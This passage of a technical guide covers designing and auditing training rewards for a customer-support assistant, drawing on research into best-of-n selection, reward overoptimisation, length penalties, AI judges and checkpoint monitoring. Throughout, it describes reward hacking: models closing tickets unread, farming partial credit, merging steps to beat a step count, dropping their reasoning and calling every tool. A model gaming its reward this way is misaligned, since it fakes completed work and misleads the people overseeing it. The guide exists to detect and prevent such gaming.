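Researchers measure this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each chosen draft, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under selection than from the original model, and then average the results. The usual formula for choosing the best of n is

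KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from the ranks of the drafts. Let u be the share of the model's possible drafts that score lower than a given draft.

1. For a random draft, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. For the best of n drafts, u has the probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1.
3. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) for the best draft, or log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u.
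4. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

With eight drafts, the result is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) A typical chosen draft is about 3.3 times as likely after selection as before. The shift grows slowly, to 1.8 nats with 16 drafts and 5.9 with 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper limit, not the exact value that earlier papers had assumed. It is nearly exact if the model hardly ever writes the same thing twice. If no reply has a probability above 1 in 10,000, the error with eight drafts is at most about 0.01 nats. But if a model has only two possible replies, both equally likely, choosing the best of eight drafts shifts it by 0.67 nats, and no number of drafts can shift it by more than 0.69. The audit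 therefore previews much less than the formula suggests when an assistant keeps sending the same stock answer.

The best evidence that selection resembles training comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model, a model trained to predict people's preferences, in place of the true goal. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised against these proxies by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning. The true score followed similar curves under both methods when plotted against the proxy score, rising at first and later falling.

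### Where the preview falls short

Eight drafts apply only mild pressure. Gao and colleagues found that the true score under selection follows the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and then declines. With eight drafts, d is about 1.1, so if the peak lies beyond that, the audit will find only improvement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same rise and fall as a common pattern in best-of-n selection.

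A metric that measures the wrong property should be easier to catch than one that works well until a model learns to game it. In some experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, and true quality fell as soon as selection began. Checking the quality of the quickest of eight drafts is therefore a fair test of minutes to closing, but a weaker test of the second kind of metric.

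A team can't use the KL divergence to work out how much training its audit corresponds to. Selecting from sampled outputs stays close to the original model, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last, so training can move the model much further. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger divergence than selection does to produce the same gain or damage, and they warn against using the divergence to compare the two methods.

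Training can also find behaviour that the sample didn't contain. Suppose the untrained model uses a trick in one draft out of 1,000. An audit of 800 drafts has a 45% chance of containing no examples of it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small models 325 times on coding tasks with known loopholes, averaging about 59,000 attempts per run. A one-in-a-thousand trick would appear dozens of times in that many attempts even if training didn't encourage it, and it would earn a reward each time.

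A trick's initial frequency also doesn't determine how soon it will take over. Deng and colleagues found that a model that cheated more often at the start could take longer to reach the point where half its attempts were cheating. The order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task also affected the timing. They built a simulator from ten runs of a small model, and it predicted the typical timing for a larger one to within about 11%. The simulator is useful for comparing training plans, but it can't replace an audit because it needs some real training runs and a reliable way to detect the cheating.

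A reward model that chooses good answers from a sample can still work poorly in training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark, then used each to choose the best of 16 answers. Benchmark scores predicted the quality of the chosen answers well, with a correlation of 0.87, but predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Some top-scoring reward models barely improved the model being trained, particularly when the two came from different model families.

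A clear failure in the audit is good evidence against a metric, because training would make the same problem worse. If the metric passes, that only justifies a short, closely watched training run.

### Comparing whole rankings

The audit described so far looks at only two drafts per ticket. If raters rank more of them, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well their ranking matches the metric's. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it as a test for rewards. It applies Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, to every pair of episodes that a person has compared:

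σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the person's. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In the paper's example, a car earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that arrives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, although most people would prefer the parked car. The four cases (a safe trip, staying parked, a crash and the risky car) make six pairs. Only the pair of the risky car and the parked car is in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

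The coefficient also applies to the three hand-written episodes from the previous section, where people ranked the real fix first, the useless link second and the ticket closed unread third.

| Metric | Same order (P) | Opposite order (Q) | Tied only under the metric (X₀) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to closing | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Repeat contact, if the ignored customer gives up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
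| Asking the customer a week later | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Closure rate | 0 | 0 | 3 | Undefined |

Closure rate gives every episode the same score, so its coefficient works out to zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A team should treat an undefined coefficient as a failure.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid game in which an agent tries to avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 episodes and chose between pairs of reward functions. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and to 95% when they had a chart of the rankings as well. They also found the work easier with the coefficient, rating the workload at 1.96 on a seven-point scale, compared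 with 3.19 without it.

The improvement is large, but the study was small and the game simple. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own performance measure, so it was more consistent than a person's would be. The study also didn't count the time ranking the episodes would take.

Twelve episodes gave a fair estimate in this game. Across 54 reward functions, coefficients from 12 episodes had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and 25 episodes raised this to 0.93. The researchers had deliberately mixed poor, middling and good episodes, and twelve similar ones would probably be much less informative.

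The coefficient is another reason to compare drafts of the same ticket. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the kind of reward shaping that doesn't alter the best policy is certain to leave the coefficient unchanged only if the episodes in each pair start from the same situation. Such shaping changes an episode's total reward by an amount that depends only on how the episode began. The totals for two drafts of one ticket therefore shift equally and stay in the same order, but drafts of different tickets could swap places.

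A fairly high coefficient can hide a serious fault, because every pair counts equally. Suppose a metric ranks seven of eight drafts in the correct order but puts the worst one first. Of the 28 pairs, 21 are in the right order and 7 are not, so the coefficient is 0.5. Yet anyone who chose the top-scoring draft would get the worst one. A team that calculates the coefficient should still compare top-scoring drafts with random ones, which would expose this fault.

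### Using an AI judge

People can rate only a dozen or so conversations a day, so teams often use a language model instead. The model's ratings also need auditing, because it may rate speed well but quality badly.

Singh and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared human ratings of 242 retail and telecom support conversations with ratings from two AI judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Human scores for how efficiently the conversation used its turns were 76% to 97% of the judges' scores, but human scores for whether the customer achieved their goal despite speech-recognition errors were only 12% to 66% of the judges'. The judges also rated the user's experience about twice as highly as people did. These ratios compare averages, so they can't show how often a judge got an individual conversation wrong. The three human raters disagreed with each other most about goal achievement, relative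 to the size of the scores, but all three were stricter than the judges on the telecom calls.

Other studies report better agreement, usually on narrower questions. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, found that a model and human annotators agreed on customers' sentiment in 87% of 500 cases, with a kappa of 0.82. The model made mistakes when the chat log lacked a screenshot or a reply, because it couldn't infer what was missing as an experienced person could. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) split each task into subgoals with grading notes and reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. However, it counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which inflates those figures.

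Pisupati and colleagues checked the judges' reasons as well as their verdicts. In about 88% of cases, people agreed with the strongest judge about where an agent had gone wrong, but they accepted its explanation in only about 65%. On customer-support episodes, 16% of one judge's criticisms were unfounded at high reasoning effort, compared with 42% at low effort. The study covered only the errors that judges reported, so it doesn't measure how many they missed, and missed errors would make a bad metric look good.

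To calibrate a judge, the team needs drafts that people have already rated, including plenty for hard tickets and plenty with top scores. The team can use half of them to improve the judge's instructions and the other half to test the result. Gupta and colleagues first require a minimum level of agreement between people, since a judge can't reliably match a standard that the raters don't share. On the disputed-claim question in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, for example, the judge's kappa with a person was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between two people. Where both people agreed, the judge matched them only 45% of the time with four categories, but 85% of the time when the researchers reduced these to two.

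The test should check ordering and strictness separately, as *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* does, because a judge can rank drafts correctly while scoring them all too high. Gupta and colleagues also list known biases, including preferences for longer answers, answers in a certain position and a model's own writing. Rating drafts one at a time avoids the position bias, and using a judge from a different model family may reduce the preference for its own writing.

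A judge that makes the same kinds of mistake on every draft does limited harm. In the worked example, suppose it approves 95% of the drafts that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't. It would then approve 63.5% of the quickest drafts and 75.5% of the random ones. The gap shrinks from 16 points to 12, but the order is right, and the team can recover the true rates:

true rate = (approved share − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20)

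The judge's mistakes are much worse when their rate depends on the type of draft. If short, confident replies persuaded the judge to approve 60% of the quickest drafts that wouldn't work, it would approve 80.3% of the quickest drafts overall, and they would now look better than the random ones. The team should measure the judge's error rates separately for top-scoring and random drafts.

### When an audit finds nothing wrong

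Human raters can make the same mistake as the judge. Quick drafts are often short and sound confident, and raters with many drafts to review may favour them. The team can test for this by including a few drafts whose quality it already knows, such as a polished reply that wouldn't work and a clumsy one that would. Raters who approve the first and reject the second are judging the writing rather than whether the reply works. Asking raters to name the step that fixes the problem before they give a verdict should help.

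The choice of tickets can also hide a fault in the metric. If the team in the worked example had drawn 100 easy tickets, it would have expected about 95 fixes whether it used the quickest drafts or the random ones. The raters could have judged every draft correctly and still found no problem with the metric. The audit report should always show results for easy and hard tickets separately, along with the number of each in the sample.

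A sample can miss a fault that does occur. Suppose raters read 60 drafts and none of them reveals another customer's details. If the true rate of such leaks is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5% when p is about 4.9%. The result is therefore compatible with leaks in almost one draft in 20. For a company with 10,000 tickets a month, that could mean nearly 500 leaks a month.

If the team finds no faults in n drafts, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 fault-free drafts, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. The team would do better to look for rare but serious faults where they are most likely, for example by sampling extra tickets from customers who share an account or ask about someone else's order.

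## Writing a reward that puts quality first

An audit can rule out a bad metric, but training still needs a reward to maximise. The designer has to choose a measure of quality and then decide how much of the reward, if any, should depend on speed.

### Four measures of quality

A support team could base the reward on an expert's rating, the customer's confirmation, a lack of repeat contact, or a checklist score. The entries below are based on how each measure works, not on a trial comparing them.

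| Measure | Delay | Cost | Main source of noise | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | Hours or days | High | Experts disagree, and can't see whether a fix lasts | Sounding thorough |
| Confirmed resolution | Minutes | Very low | Many customers leave without a word, and others say thanks too soon | Pressing the customer for a yes |
| No repeat contact | A week, or whatever the period is | Very low | Customers who give up look like customers with a fix | Hiding the contact link |
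| Checklist | Seconds, if software can check the items | Low once someone has written it | Some items don't suit some tickets | Completing the easy items and skipping the repair |

Experts may be the best judges of quality, but they are too slow to supply the reward directly. One person working at the pace of Singh and colleagues' raters would need 4,000 to 6,000 working days to judge every attempt in an average *SimHack* training run. Expert ratings are more useful for checking a faster measure, or for training a model to imitate the experts.

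Confirmed resolution and repeat contact have to come from live service, because simulated customers have no real problem to fix.

A checklist also works with simulated customers and gives a result immediately. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) scores coding agents before they finish, using checklists drawn from earlier successes and failures. It adapts the checklists to the task and its stage, because a step that helps early on may be useless later. A support team could do something similar by finding which early steps in past tickets were associated with problems that stayed fixed.

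Checklists can encourage models to pad their writing with sentences that are correct but add nothing. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a checker rewarded small reasoning models for each sentence that was faithful to a source text. The models learned to pad in this way, and the researchers had to penalise repetition.

The weights in a checklist matter too. If five items are worth 0.2 each and only one of them is the repair, an assistant can earn 0.8 without repairing anything. It is safer to give no reward unless the repair works. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward like this for two models trained for coding, which earn a positive reward only if they pass the task's tests. A support team could plant a fault in a test copy of its payment system and have software check whether a payment goes through afterwards. That check would be quick and hard to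 fake, but it wouldn't show whether the customer understood the advice. The team can use expert ratings and repeat contact to assess that, and these measures stay more trustworthy if they are kept out of the reward.

### What a price per minute does

Suppose the team adds speed to the reward by giving the assistant 1 for each fix and subtracting *c* for every minute it spends. On the hard tickets in the invented example, the assistant can spend the full 30 minutes on each ticket, rush it in 15, or close it unread.

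| Policy on hard tickets | Average reward | If c = 0.01 | If c = 0.02 | If c = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort | 0.60 − 30c | **0.30** | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Rushing | 0.35 − 15c | 0.20 | **0.05** | −0.10 |
| Closing unread | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.00** |

Full effort and rushing score the same when 0.60 − 30c = 0.35 − 15c, which gives c ≈ 0.0167. Rushing and closing unread score the same when 0.35 = 15c, or c ≈ 0.0233. Full effort therefore scores highest when c is below 0.0167, rushing when c is between 0.0167 and 0.0233, and closing unread when c is above 0.0233.

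These numbers are easier to judge as 1/*c*, the number of minutes a fix is worth. Full effort earns more reward if a fix is worth more than an hour. At *c* = 0.03, which may look small, a fix is worth 33 minutes, and training would favour abandoning every hard ticket. A designer can calculate *c* by dividing the cost of a minute by the value of a fix. If a minute of computing costs 5 cents and a fix is worth $10 (also invented), *c* should be 0.005, well inside the safe range.

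A bad choice of *c* would be hard to spot from the easy tickets. They take 5 minutes and are fixed 95% of the time, so working on them earns more reward than closing them unread until *c* reaches 0.19. With *c* anywhere between 0.0233 and 0.19, the policy with the highest reward fixes the easy tickets and abandons the hard ones. Average time falls to 3.5 minutes, and the share of problems fixed falls to 66.5%.

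*PACE* (2026) derives the same dilemma for models that solve reasoning problems. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token reduces the reward by α, a problem that needs at least L tokens is worth solving only if α is below 1/L. A penalty low enough to keep the longest problems worth solving hardly affects the short ones, but a penalty high enough to shorten the easy answers makes the hard problems not worth attempting.

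A weak measure of quality narrows the safe range for c further. Suppose the team rewards the absence of repeat contact, and 40% of customers with an unsolved problem never come back. Full effort then appears to succeed on 76% of hard tickets, rushing on 61% and closing unread on 40%. The gap between full effort and rushing shrinks from 25 points to 15. Rushing therefore earns the most reward once c passes 0.01, instead of 0.0167, and closing unread earns the most once c passes 0.014.

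### Counting speed only when the problem is fixed

A simple repair is to let time reduce the reward for a fix, without charging for time on a failure:

reward = fixed × (1 − c × minutes)

Closing a ticket unread now earns nothing, and any fix earns something provided *c* isn't too large. But full effort averages 0.60 × (1 − 30c) and rushing averages 0.35 × (1 − 15c), so the assistant still does better by rushing once *c* exceeds 0.25/12.75, or about 0.0196. That threshold is only slightly higher than before. If *c* exceeds 1/15, even a 15-minute fix has a negative reward, so closing the ticket unread is again the best choice.

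A cap on the deduction solves both problems. *RetroAgent* (2026), which trains a model to plan the synthesis of chemicals, deducts at most 0.3 for using too many search steps and at most 0.3 for an overlong route. A complete route starts at 1, so it keeps at least 0.4 before small deductions for faulty tool calls, while a failed search scores −1 or lower. In the support example, suppose the deduction for time is capped at 0.3 per fix. Full effort then averages at least 0.60 × 0.7 = 0.42, and rushing averages at most 0.35, so full effort scores higher however high *c* is. The same is true for any cap up to 1 − 0.35/0.60, or about 0.42.

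Other designs soften the penalty. *FrogNano* (2026), a coding agent, can use up to N tokens without penalty. A successful run of n tokens earns 1 if n is at most N and 1 − α ln(n/N) if n is larger, and a failed run earns zero at any length. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the reward for success by a small fraction with each token, so the reward is never negative. In the support example, a discount would favour rushing only if a fix lost more than about 3.5% of its remaining value every minute.

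All of these repairs require a measure that distinguishes fixed tickets from abandoned ones. If the team counts a ticket as fixed whenever there is no repeat contact, closing tickets unread "succeeds" 40% of the time and takes no minutes. It then earns a higher reward than both honest policies once *c* exceeds about 0.023, even though speed counts only after an apparent fix.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar incentive: a model can avoid a penalty for exceeding its budget by giving up on questions it hasn't solved. The paper's remedy is to penalise wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused. The Laguna models lose 0.1 reward if they quit before making a minimum number of tool calls. A support assistant could lose reward for closing a ticket before looking up the account, though it might then do the lookup and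 close the ticket anyway.

### Setting a floor on quality

The team can set the lowest acceptable share of problems fixed and look for the fastest policy that meets it. One way to train for this is to value each fix at λ minutes, starting with a guess for λ, so that the reward is λ × fixed − minutes. After each round of training, the team raises λ if too few problems were fixed and lowers it if more than enough were. λ equals 1/c, so this method searches for the penalty per minute instead of relying on the designer's guess.

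*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning models. Its method keeps reducing the number of tokens allowed per question while accuracy stays above a threshold. The weight on accuracy is small during this time and grows if accuracy falls below the threshold.

A policy can meet a floor on the average fix rate while fixing fewer hard problems. If the support team requires 80% of problems to be fixed, the fastest policy gives 40% of the hard tickets their full time and rushes the rest. Average time falls from 12.5 minutes to 9.8, but the share of hard problems fixed is 45%, compared with 60% at full effort. A separate floor for hard tickets prevents this. The team also needs enough tickets to measure the fix rate precisely, since a measured rate of 80% from 400 tickets has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

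### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping gives a model partial credit, such as a bonus for each diagnostic test, when success is too rare to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often "farm" this credit by repeating the early steps that earn it. In the paper's calculus example, a model is penalised 0.3 for going round in circles without reaching the answer.

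Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of hint that makes such farming pointless. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the situation is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on future reward, or 1 if there is none.

Suppose a new support ticket has a potential of 0, a diagnosed one 0.3, a repaired one 0.6 and a closed one 0. An assistant that works through the stages gets +0.3, +0.3 and −0.6, which sum to 0. Repeating a test doesn't change the ticket's stage, so it adds no reward. A plain bonus of 0.3 per test would give 1.2 for four tests, more than the reward for a fix.

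With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel over a whole episode and leave Φ(end) − Φ(start). If every ending has a potential of 0, the total reward for every attempt at the same ticket shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any hint that isn't of this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

The guarantee also holds for a bad reward. If the underlying reward is minus one per minute, closing tickets unread is the best policy with or without hints. These hints also have no effect in some common training methods. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the experiments below use, has the model make several attempts at a problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If it uses only the total reward for each attempt, subtracting the average removes the hints. They can help only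 if the method assigns credit to individual steps.

### Length penalties in reasoning models

The closest tested case of rewarding speed comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Long working takes time and money, so many researchers penalise it. Most of the tests use mathematics, where software can check the final answer, so their measure of quality is much better than any a support team is likely to have.

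Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A correct answer earned 1, and the model lost 0.01 for each step beyond the shortest correct attempt. When they removed the reward for correctness but kept the step penalty, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 8.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full reward scored 92.0%.

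The full reward had a subtler weakness because Wu and colleagues counted each paragraph as a step. At first the model cut redundant steps, as they intended, but later it began merging several steps into one long paragraph. The step count kept falling while the total length levelled off, so they ended training as soon as the outputs stopped getting shorter.

Counting tokens avoids that trick but allows a worse one, in which the model stops writing out its reasoning. Wu and colleagues also trained a model with ShorterBetter, an earlier method that penalises tokens. The model's accuracy was stable for about 200 training steps and then declined, and eventually the model wrote no reasoning before its answer. When they replaced their own step penalty with a token penalty, accuracy on MATH500 was only 64.2%.

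### Hard problems lose the most

In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a strict limit of 4,096 tokens, counting unfinished answers as wrong. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 77.7% on MATH500, and from 28.9% to 19.2%, a loss of about a third, on the 2024 AIME, a much harder American competition. Before training, more than 75% of the model's AIME answers ran past 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500.

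A fixed penalty for each step can do similar damage even when average accuracy improves. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty on the same small model in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Average accuracy over five sets of problems rose from 47.7% to 49.1%, but accuracy fell from 26.7% to 25.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 23.5% to 20.6% on the 2025 AIME.

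Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so drops of that size are weak evidence by themselves. Stronger evidence comes from a version that Li and colleagues trained without a length penalty, which scored 52.5% on average and 32.5% on the 2024 AIME. Training without the penalty made the model better at mathematics, and adding the fixed penalty cancelled most of the gain.

In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Li and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation, that hard problems need long answers and so receive the largest penalty. Many methods therefore adjust the penalty to the problem. Li and colleagues' own method penalises an answer only when it is longer than the median correct attempt at the same problem, and puts most of the penalty on the steps that do least to raise the model's confidence in the right answer. In *Not All Tokens Matter*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) do much the same with individual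 tokens.

Adjusting for difficulty doesn't always help. *The Halt Vector* (2026) first compared a single limit with a separate budget for each problem on 3,000 stored problems, without training anything. The single limit left about 52% of the problems with no useful signal, while the separate budgets left about 1%. But after actual training, using the same penalty for every problem beat all the individual budgets on problems from another American competition. It still saved only 5.9% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.3%.

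### Why bonuses for correct answers hold up better

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (June 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues investigated why length penalties so often ruin a model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, for 1,200 steps with different rewards, with 16 attempts at each problem. The original model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and used 5,553 tokens per answer. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer and deducted up to 0.3 for length, whether the answer was right or wrong. With this reward, accuracy was still 86.8% after 400 steps, but by the end it had fallen to 68.0% and the average answer had shrunk to 561 tokens.

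All eight methods that scored wrong answers on a continuous scale of length collapsed in a similar way, including one that gave that part of the reward a weight of just 0.01. This happens because of how GRPO compares attempts.

1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.
2. If all 16 attempts are wrong and length doesn't count, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.
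3. If length counts even slightly, it is the only difference between the attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so 0.01 pushes as hard as 0.3.
4. The model learns to give shorter wrong answers, and the habit spreads to problems it could have solved.

Suppose a group has two answers, both wrong, of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens. After the division, the shorter one scores +1 and the longer one −1, the same scores a right and a wrong answer would get in another group. If length counts only for correct answers, both score 0.

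A score standardised in this way can't exceed about 3.9 in a group of 16, so Lee and colleagues are wrong that the push grows without limit as the lengths converge. The problem is that the push doesn't shrink when the weight does. Their printed formula for the runs with small weights also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the reverse of what the explanation requires, though this may be a misprint. The run with the 0.3 deduction clearly did penalise long answers, and it collapsed too.

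Wu and colleagues provide some independent support. They normally skip any problem that the model gets wrong on every attempt. When they stopped skipping them, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 78.4%.

Rewarding brevity only in correct answers is safer, but Lee and colleagues found that it isn't enough. Of two models they trained this way from different random starts, one finished at 84.4% with 59% fewer tokens, and the other collapsed to 59.6%. When all 16 attempts are right, length is again the only difference between them, so the same arithmetic can cause a collapse. *FrogNano* avoids both cases by discarding groups whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, and only then applying the length penalty.

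Lee and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the brevity bonus during training. They raise its weight by 2% at a time while accuracy holds up, and cut it by 5% at a time if accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more over the last 100 steps. They also base the length budget on the model's recent correct answers. The trained model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 62% fewer tokens, but its accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale still fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The rule could also miss a slow decline that a fixed accuracy floor would catch, since a model that lost 1.9 points every 100 steps would never trigger the cut.

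### Shorter answers with little or no loss

Several of these methods made answers much shorter without lowering accuracy, and some raised it.

| Study and reward | Test | Change in accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: penalty for extra steps (7 billion parameters) | MATH500 | +0.2 points | −67% |
| The same | AIME 2024 | −3.3 points | −70% |
| Liu and colleagues: cutoff at 4,096 tokens (1.5 billion) | AIME 2024 | −9.7 points | −84% |
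| Liu and colleagues: bonus for short correct answers, adjusted for difficulty | AIME 2024 | +6.1 points | −63% |
| Li and colleagues: fixed penalty per step (1.5 billion) | AIME 2024 | −1.5 points | −74% |
| Li and colleagues: penalty on the least useful steps | AIME 2024 | +7.2 points | −61% |
| Lee and colleagues: adaptive bonus for correct answers (1.7 billion) | MATH-500 | −0.4 points | −62% |

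On the AIME, 3.3 points is a single problem, so Wu and colleagues' loss there could easily be chance.

Not all of the improvement comes from the penalty. Li and colleagues' best method averaged 53.4% over the five sets of problems, less than a point above the version with no length penalty. The penalty mainly shortened the answers, from an average of 5,726 tokens to 3,486, without reducing accuracy. Lee and colleagues also trained a model on correctness alone, with no reward for speed. It kept the original accuracy and used 26% fewer tokens.

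*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a common training method, which averages its error over all the tokens in an answer, tends to favour shorter answers when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. Training on problems a model never solves therefore makes its answers longer, while training on problems it sometimes solves makes them more concise. The paper reports that a second phase of training on solvable problems shortened answers while accuracy held or rose.

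They also point out that correct answers are shorter to begin with. On MATH500, one model's correct answers averaged 3,204 tokens and its wrong ones 10,436. But difficulty may explain this, as it did in the support log, so the comparison can't show that cutting an answer short would make it more accurate.

Once a model has stopped padding its answers, shortening them further may reduce accuracy. *DLER* (2025) compared several length penalties on a 7-billion-parameter model using an improved training recipe. Changing the penalty no longer made answers both shorter and more accurate. Each penalty gave a different balance between length and accuracy, and a simple cutoff did about as well as the more complicated penalties.

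These results suggest that a modest reward for speed is reasonable for a support team if its assistant wastes time and the team can verify each fix. They support it much less if the team can judge a fix only by the customer's thanks or silence.

### Rewarding thoroughness alone

Removing speed from the reward can lead to the opposite mistake. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer chemistry questions with software tools. A typical question needed about three tool calls. One version of the reward measured only recall, the share of the necessary calls that the model made, and did not penalise extra calls.

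The model made 98% of the necessary calls by calling almost everything. It averaged 18.33 calls per question where 3.15 were needed, and about half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes it used up its budget without giving an answer.

The repair was to reward precision as well, meaning the share of the model's calls that were necessary. The two combine in the F1 score:

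F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first model's F1 for choosing tools was 33%, because its recall was 98% but its precision was only 20%. A model trained on an F1 reward averaged 3.06 calls, always finished, and scored 92%.

*ASTRA* (2026) found that training on recall alone made conversations with tools grow rapidly longer, while training on precision alone made them much shorter. Both runs collapsed, but training on the combined reward was stable. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards recall but deducts for tool calls beyond a small allowance, and gives the full reward for making no calls when a question needs none.

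Even the better chemistry reward checked only the tool calls, not the answer. Dariani and colleagues added it to ordinary training on worked examples. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of correct answers rose from 65.5% to 68.5%. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, the tool score also improved, but the share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. On 200 questions that fall could be chance, but the reward did not penalise wrong answers.

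## Checking during training and before launch

A sensible reward can still lead to bad work once a model starts to optimise it. One of the chemistry models in the previous section got better at choosing tools but gave fewer correct answers. The researchers could see this only because they also counted correct answers, which were not part of the reward. A team training a support assistant likewise needs a measure of quality that is separate from the reward, and needs to check it often enough to stop training in time.

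### A routine for each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. The team can treat each one as a possible final version and check it the same way.

1. Before training, set aside a fixed set of tickets that training will never use, most of them hard.
2. Choose a measure of quality and keep it out of the reward.
3. At each checkpoint, have the saved model handle the fixed tickets, and have people rate the results as they would in an output audit. Mix in some replies from the untrained model.
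4. Read about 20 of the training episodes that have earned the most reward since the last checkpoint.
5. Plot the reward and the rated quality side by side.
6. Apply stopping rules that the team wrote before training began.

The replies from the untrained model help detect changes in the raters' standards. If the raters have become stricter since the first week, they will give the old replies lower scores too.

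Ratings can show that quality has fallen, but they often don't show why. Reading the top-scoring episodes helps the team find the cause, because a trick that earns reward should appear among them early. If hundreds of episodes tie for the top score, the team can read a random 20.

Simple counts of behaviour are also useful. Stoianov and colleagues recorded how often their support agent looked things up. In some early training runs, it had nearly stopped consulting the company's documents and was answering from memory.

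The team should set its stopping rules before it sees any results, as with the limit for an audit. One rule might be to stop if the share of hard problems fixed falls by a specified amount, and another to stop at once if a reply reveals another customer's details. The rules should also name the person who can overrule them.

### How many tickets to rate

To detect a fall in the share of problems fixed from p₁ to p₂, the team needs to rate about

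n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tickets at each checkpoint. The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level.

In the invented example, the formula gives about 430 tickets, as before, to detect the overall fall from 84.5% to 77%. About 59 hard tickets are enough to detect the fall from 60% to 35% on hard tickets alone. Easy tickets mostly dilute the effect, but the team should still include about 20 in case training unexpectedly damages the easy work.

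Several things change these numbers:

- Using the same tickets every time helps, because some of the luck in the draw cancels out. If two checkpoints' results on a ticket are related only through its difficulty, the 430 drops to about 307. The 59 doesn't change, since those tickets are all hard.
- Mistakes in rating hurt. If raters approve 95% of the replies that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't, the gap on hard tickets shrinks from 25 points to about 19, and the 59 rises to about 106.
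- Checking repeatedly produces false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one. Testing each checkpoint at 0.5% instead keeps the total below 5%, but it raises the 59 to about 100.

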